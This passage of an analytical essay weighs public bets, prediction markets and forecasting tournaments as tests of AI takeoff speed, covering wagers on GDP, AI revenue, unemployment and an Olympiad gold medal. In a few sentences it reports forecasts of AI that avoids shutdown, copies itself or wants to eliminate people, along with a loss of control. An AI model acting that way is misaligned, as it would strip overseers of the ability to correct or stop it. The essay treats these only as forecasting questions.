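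Alexander's numbers create a larger problem for growth as a test of takeoff. His median estimate is that AI will take four years to go from human level to clearly smarter than the top geniuses in most fields, which is shorter than his median diffusion gap. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI reaches human level in 2031 and automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. GDP "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s, years after Moll would have won the bet, and at around the same time people lose the ability to stop an AI that wants to eliminate them.

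If regulation or slow adoption kept companies from using new AI systems until much stronger ones existed, AI could improve smoothly for a decade while economic growth barely changed. Christiano's argument for visible growth depends on companies using the weaker systems as they become available. Ordinary growth right up to the takeoff would fit Yudkowsky's economic forecast, but it would not show that the technology had advanced suddenly.

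Someone can expect an intelligence explosion and still hesitate to bet on early economic growth. In the discussion *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a reader pressed one such writer to offer a bolder bet. The writer answered that growth of 10% by 2029 was probably less than 50% likely, and that the explosion might be about a decade away.

### Choosing what to measure

Moll and MacAskill chose an official statistic, which leaves little to argue about but may miss part of what AI produces. Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, instead bet on world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", as Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* puts it. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year up to the end of 2044, output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays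 $1,000, so he breaks even if the probability of such a year is about 17%.

Caplan judges the bet, so Karnofsky is trusting his opponent to rule against his own side. In return, Caplan has promised to count production that official figures might leave out. Karnofsky's example was AI systems that build huge amounts of things in space for their own purposes, without selling anything to people.

Output would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years, while growth of 3% a year would multiply it by only 1.8. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period. He can win through a steady boom, a sudden leap or a catastrophe that halves the economy, and extinction would probably also count as a win for him under the terms. The bet therefore tests whether something extreme will happen, but not how abruptly.

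An indicator can also fail to match the bettor's own theory, as happened to Remmelt Ellen, who bet $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. They describe the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Ellen needed two of three things to happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
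- Nvidia's data-centre revenue in any quarter is below $8.5 billion.

Ellen thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment, while customers might mostly keep paying for their subscriptions. He had wanted to bet on venture-capital deals or company valuations. Abramovitch worried that interest rates, tariffs or one large funding round could move those numbers for reasons unrelated to AI, so they settled on revenue. Ellen could therefore have been right about the crash and still lost. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to a quarter and later to an eighth, while Abramovitch put Ellen's chance at about 4%.

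By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each earned more than the thresholds for both years. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025. Only the Nvidia condition could still be met, which wasn't enough for Abramovitch's opponent to win, so Abramovitch asked for payment before the deadline. Both men expected AI to develop more gradually than in scenarios where AGI arrives in 2027, so his win is no evidence about takeoff.

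Unemployment is also an imperfect measure of AI's effects, because rapid growth could keep it low. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, describes a bet in which he pays Manheim $2,000 if American unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027 and receives $1,000 for charity if it doesn't. One reader took Grilo's side because AI would have to replace workers faster than they could find other jobs in a booming economy. Manheim could therefore lose even if AI was transforming the economy.

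### What the winnings are worth

People who bet on explosive growth collect when everyone is richer and an extra dollar matters less. Moll's bet adjusts the stakes for consumer prices, so the money buys as much as before, but the adjustment doesn't account for how much less it matters to a richer winner. If a dollar is half as useful to both sides after a boom, the 4 to 1 odds are fair when the probability of a boom is 33% instead of 20%.

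Barnett and Caplan dealt with this by setting the stakes in shares. If Caplan loses, he will owe whatever $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 in July 2023 is worth by then. Barnett will owe the value of $500 invested on the same day if he loses. Caplan explained that $2,000 in cash would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right. Shares solve the problem only if the gains from AI go to companies in the index.

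The money may be worth more to MacAskill in a boom. If he wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or related risks. If a dollar then does twice as much good as it otherwise would, MacAskill should accept the bet at any probability of winning above 11%. But the donation is most useful if the charity still has time to spend it. A slow takeoff might leave years for that, while a fast one might be over before the Bureau of Economic Analysis had published the quarterly data that won MacAskill the bet.

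The views are also hard to separate with bets on the stock market. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) responds to Tyler Cowen, who challenged people worried about AI risk to turn their fears into investment forecasts. Yglesias reports that most of the advice he has had from such people was bullish, including buying Nvidia shares and options that pay off if the whole market rises sharply. Like the optimists, they expect AI to become enormously powerful, and that belief matters more to an investor than the chance that AI kills everyone.

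## Are bets a better test of forecasters than tournaments, markets and graded predictions?

Bets are not a better test of who forecasts well. In a tournament, the same people answer many questions and every answer is scored, while a bet covers one question that the two bettors chose themselves. Bets are better at getting named people to commit to terms and to admit afterwards that they lost.

The AI gold medal of 2025 allows a direct comparison, because bettors, traders and tournament forecasters had all given odds or dates for it.

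### Who expected the gold medal?

On Metaculus, 296 people have contributed to *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question much like the one Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on. Traders on Manifold bet on whether either man would acknowledge a gold. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the medal in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

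| Date | Forecaster | Forecast of an AI gold |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Metaculus | Median date 2043 |
| November 2021 | Christiano | 8% by the 2025 contest |
| November 2021 | Yudkowsky | At least 16% by the end of 2025 |
| July 2022 | Metaculus | Median date 2029 |
| June–October 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% by 2025 |
| June–October 2022 | Tournament experts | 8.6% by 2025 |
| July 2024, after the silver-level score | Manifold | 69% by the end of 2025 |
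| October 2024 | Metaculus | Median date July 2026 |
| January 2025 | Manifold | 81–85% by the end of 2025 |
| March 2025 | Metaculus | Median date 2026 |
| 12 July 2025 | Manifold | 45% by the end of 2025 |
| After OpenAI's announcement | Manifold | 93% by the end of 2025 |

The superforecasters gave the lowest probability, although the institute had chosen them for their records on other subjects. Christiano lost his bet, but his 8% was 3.5 times their 2.3%, so he beat them by 1.8 bits. Yudkowsky beat him by only one bit. The superforecasters also answered several months after Christiano did, around the time Google's Minerva model passed 50% on the MATH benchmark.

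Forecasters had already underestimated progress on easier mathematics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in mid-2021 in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. Progress was far faster than they expected. Steinhardt held another contest for 2023, and their forecasts were again too low, though experts in the field gave even lower ones. Steinhardt also had Alexander Wei, then his doctoral student, make his low forecast for MATH.

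Traders on Manifold were much closer, but they had far more information by then, so their price can't be compared directly with a forecast from 2021. The price rose above 80% after OpenAI announced its o3 model, although some traders complained that such models had trouble writing rigorous proofs. It then fell to about 45% before the contest in July. A forecast left unchanged since January would have been closer to the outcome, but one event isn't enough to show that 45% was a bad price.

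### What counted as a gold medal?

Markets with slightly different wording showed very different odds. On 25 May 2025, the page for Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* showed a 77% chance that the first gold would come in 2025. The same page listed the market on the Yudkowsky bet at 69% and another market on the 2025 contest at 52%. No AI had won gold before, so all three covered nearly the same event. The first market had only 14 traders, which may explain part of the gap. The other two had different rules, and traders on the Yudkowsky market didn't know whether it would pay out for a gold-level attempt made after the contest.

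By early July, the market with the stricter rules, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, stood at 44%. Christiano had by then explained how he would judge the result, and the price on his bet was almost the same.

Some questions about the medal did not resolve to yes. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to no because the winning models were unreleased. The Metaculus question requires an open-source AI, so it stayed open after July 2025. On Polymarket, which uses real money, a market with a volume of $1 million depended on whether the IMO Grand Challenge or a separate prize for open AI mathematicians declared a winner by the end of 2025. In the last trades listed on Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a share that would pay $1 if the market resolved to yes cost a tenth of a cent. A trader who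 predicted exactly what OpenAI and Google DeepMind would achieve could still have lost their whole stake in that market.

The Metaculus medians in the table are therefore too late by the lag forecasters expected for an open-source system. On 4 July 2025, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) listed a median of 21 June 2026 for an open-source gold and 10 January 2026 for one by a publicly available language model. An AI won gold about two weeks later, without having to meet either condition.

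### Why one question is a poor test

Tournaments usually grade forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score for stating what they believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If he says 90% instead, he expects 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

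An ordinary bet gives much less information than a graded prediction. Someone who takes even odds shows only that he thinks the event is more than 50% likely, and he wins the same amount whether he believed 51% or 99%. Christiano avoided this by scoring the Olympiad bet with likelihood ratios, which also reward forecasters for giving the probability they actually believe. But Yudkowsky had given only a minimum, "at least 16%", and not an exact probability.

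Yudkowsky's 16% forecast on the gold medal question gets a Brier score of 0.71, where lower is better. The tournament's experts score 0.84, Christiano 0.85 and the superforecasters 0.95. A person who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would beat them all here with 0.25, and only a larger set of questions would reveal that person's ignorance.

The tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. On the four AI results discussed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts did much better than the superforecasters:

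| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour, or six bits. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. For example, their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. Anyone who had watched the two groups bet only on AI would have thought the experts far better forecasters, the opposite of what they would have concluded from bets only on hydrogen.

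Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would have failed to predict the gold medal. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. A bet between two people can't benefit from this because there is no crowd whose forecasts can be combined.

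A tournament with enough shared questions can detect small differences in skill. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model tested. No plausible number of bets between the two would have shown a gap that small.

### How bettors choose their questions and opponents

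People bet on the questions where they disagree most, so those questions are a biased sample of their beliefs. Suppose two equally good forecasters each give probabilities for a hundred events. The event on which they differ most will often be one where one of them made an unusually bad guess. Winning a bet on that event shows that the loser made a mistake, but it doesn't show that the loser makes more mistakes than the winner overall.

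In his comment on Manifold, Christiano blames his very low first estimate partly on "adverse selection", because Yudkowsky picked the prediction he most disagreed with. He also thinks that people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in fields they know well, and that a wish to be consistent kept his final number down. But he says the main reason he lost was that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

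Bettors also choose their opponents. A list of bets leaves out most people with moderate views, who have less to gain at the odds on offer. Vassar bet at even odds that no AI would win an IMO gold medal by 2026, and lost $500. In a comment on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a reader put the chance at 30–35% for an AI that had not trained on earlier contest problems. His forecast was closer to the truth than that of anyone who was sure no AI would win gold, but it isn't in the record of bets because he didn't bet.

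Winners then have more reason than losers to tell people about their bets. The sceptics' lost bets make AI optimists look like good forecasters, but a list of predictions about 2025 gives the opposite impression. *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve of them. The only one marked fully correct is Gary Marcus's prediction about the tasks in his bet with Brundage. Most of the others were too bullish:

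- Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the next year.
- Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a small set of famous problems in mathematics, in 2025.
- Victor Taelin, in his $100,000 betting offer, defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.
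- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months.
- One forecaster on X expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects. The highest score was about 37%.

This list isn't a fair sample either. Its compiler points out that people who make striking predictions about the next year or two are more likely to expect impressive AI. Marking predictions true or false also hides how wrong they were. McLau's 60% gets a Brier score of 0.36, where lower is better, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters on the Olympiad. At least one of the failed predictions missed only on timing. A forecaster thought that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, could match OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter of 2025, and DeepSeek released a model with a similar score in the fourth. A bet with that deadline would have lost, just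 as it would have if the forecast had been wrong by decades.

### Forecasts on a shared list

A common list of questions removes much of this bias, because forecasters answer questions they didn't choose. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes 421 responses to the same survey about 2025. The median forecasts were close on four of five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. On the fifth, a set of cybersecurity tasks, forecasters expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. They were much further off on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized total of $16 billion by December, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

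Most of the survey's forecasters had come through a newsletter about AI, so they were not a representative group. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasters with timelines that short did about as well as those with longer ones. One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Someone may expect AGI to take decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work, and a bet on a benchmark will not show whether he is right.

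Ajeya Cotra came third, but in a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also said she had "completely bombed" the revenue question, with a forecast of about $17 billion. She suspects that an outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of the error.

For 2026 she published a wider range of forecasts. She expected combined revenue of $110 billion, with a 60% chance that it would fall between $60 billion and $300 billion. She also named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage roughly four of the first five and one of the second five. These ten forecasts test her judgment at two levels of confidence, which a single bet can't do.

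She checked the ten tasks in August, with help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Among the five easier tasks, AI had clearly beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem. It had probably made a passable visual novel (a simple story game), and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute film. She could not tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Among the five harder tasks, organising a wedding was still far off. But AI had produced enough new mathematics that she thought her forecast about a publishable paper had failed "in spirit". She judged that the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster overall than she had predicted.

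She didn't think this meant she should raise her other probabilities by a similar amount. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Nearly every bet in this field relies on such tasks, since bettors need terms they can check.

Some of her forecasts for 2026 are about takeoff itself. She gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She gave 5% to an AI better than the top human expert in every field, and 0.5% to a loss of control that even the American military couldn't reverse. If the first doesn't happen, someone who had called it impossible will score only 0.15 bits better than her. Forecasts like these are directly relevant, but it would take many years of them to distinguish her record from a sceptic's.

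### How much can a short-term question settle?

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for short-term questions that would do better. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why and to agree on tests. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. The other eleven were experts who were concerned about the risk, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

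The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many said the project's arguments hadn't caused these changes. The institute found that each group could summarise the other's case well, although one reader noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

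The participants mainly had to find cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. Most of these questions were due to resolve by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected one of its top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%.

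A general reason short-term questions close so little of a large gap is that consistent forecasters can't expect a future answer to move their forecasts in a particular direction. If they could, they would already have changed their forecasts. So if both sides give the same probability to each answer, they should expect the gap to stay the same on average. A question brings them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely the answers are, in which case they could also bet on it.

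Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. Both consider whether a certain dangerous ability will appear by 2030.

| | Chance the ability appears | Risk estimate if it does | Risk estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 60% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.4% | 0.025% |

The gap between the two forecasters' estimates is now 19.9 points. If the ability appears, the sceptic loses the bet and quadruples his estimate, but the gap grows to 24.6 points because the worried forecaster's estimate rises by more. If it doesn't appear, the gap shrinks to about 12.5 points. Using the average of their probabilities that it will appear, 40%, the expected gap is 17.3 points. Resolving the question would therefore narrow the gap by 13% on average, more than twice the institute's 5%.

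Most AI bets are about capabilities or near-term economic effects, and neither seemed a strong crux in the collaboration. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Such a sceptic could lose a capability bet every year until 2030 and still have little reason to change his mind about extinction.

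Several bets would narrow the gap more than one would, but slowly. If each closed 5% of the remaining gap, halving it would take fourteen bets, and more in practice, because the same advances in AI would decide many of them. The tournament's results also suggest that a good short-term record is a weak guide to the long term. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

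The 5% figure comes from 22 people and is about catastrophe, so it doesn't apply directly to the speed of takeoff. Christiano and Yudkowsky are also closer to each other on the danger of AI than these two groups were. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025). For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, which may be the study's most discouraging result for bettors.

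### What bets do better

No single person is responsible for a tournament median, so readers can't ask one forecaster what went wrong with the superforecasters' 2.3%. Christiano, by contrast, has explained his 8% in detail, and he had written down how he would change his views if he lost. Under the post about Vassar's bet, he also wrote that a gold in 2023 would make him expect transformative AI well before 2030. He said he would be surprised if 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation, with suitable training data, couldn't take AI from an Olympiad gold to transformative research.

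Vassar's opponent bet for a similar reason. He thought many people had no definite view of what AI would be able to do, so nothing that happened would surprise them. He thought that if they committed to a prediction beforehand, they might notice when they were wrong.

Bettors can also settle unclear cases by discussing what they meant. When a trader asked in May 2025 how the Olympiad bet would resolve in such cases, Yudkowsky replied on Manifold that he and Christiano would probably work it out and write it up. This frustrated traders, who had to guess what the two men would decide, but it kept the result tied to their disagreement. The Polymarket terms instead depended on whether someone else awarded a prize.

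Cotra shows that a named forecaster can publish probabilities, keep score and admit large errors without betting. But she has no opponent with a reason to check her scoring. She was inclined to rule against herself on the mathematics paper, but other forecasters are easier on themselves, as Scott Alexander was when he claimed victory in his image bet after three months. One reader of her 2026 forecasts offered to bet her up to $10,000 against short timelines, if the two could find terms that both expected to profit from.
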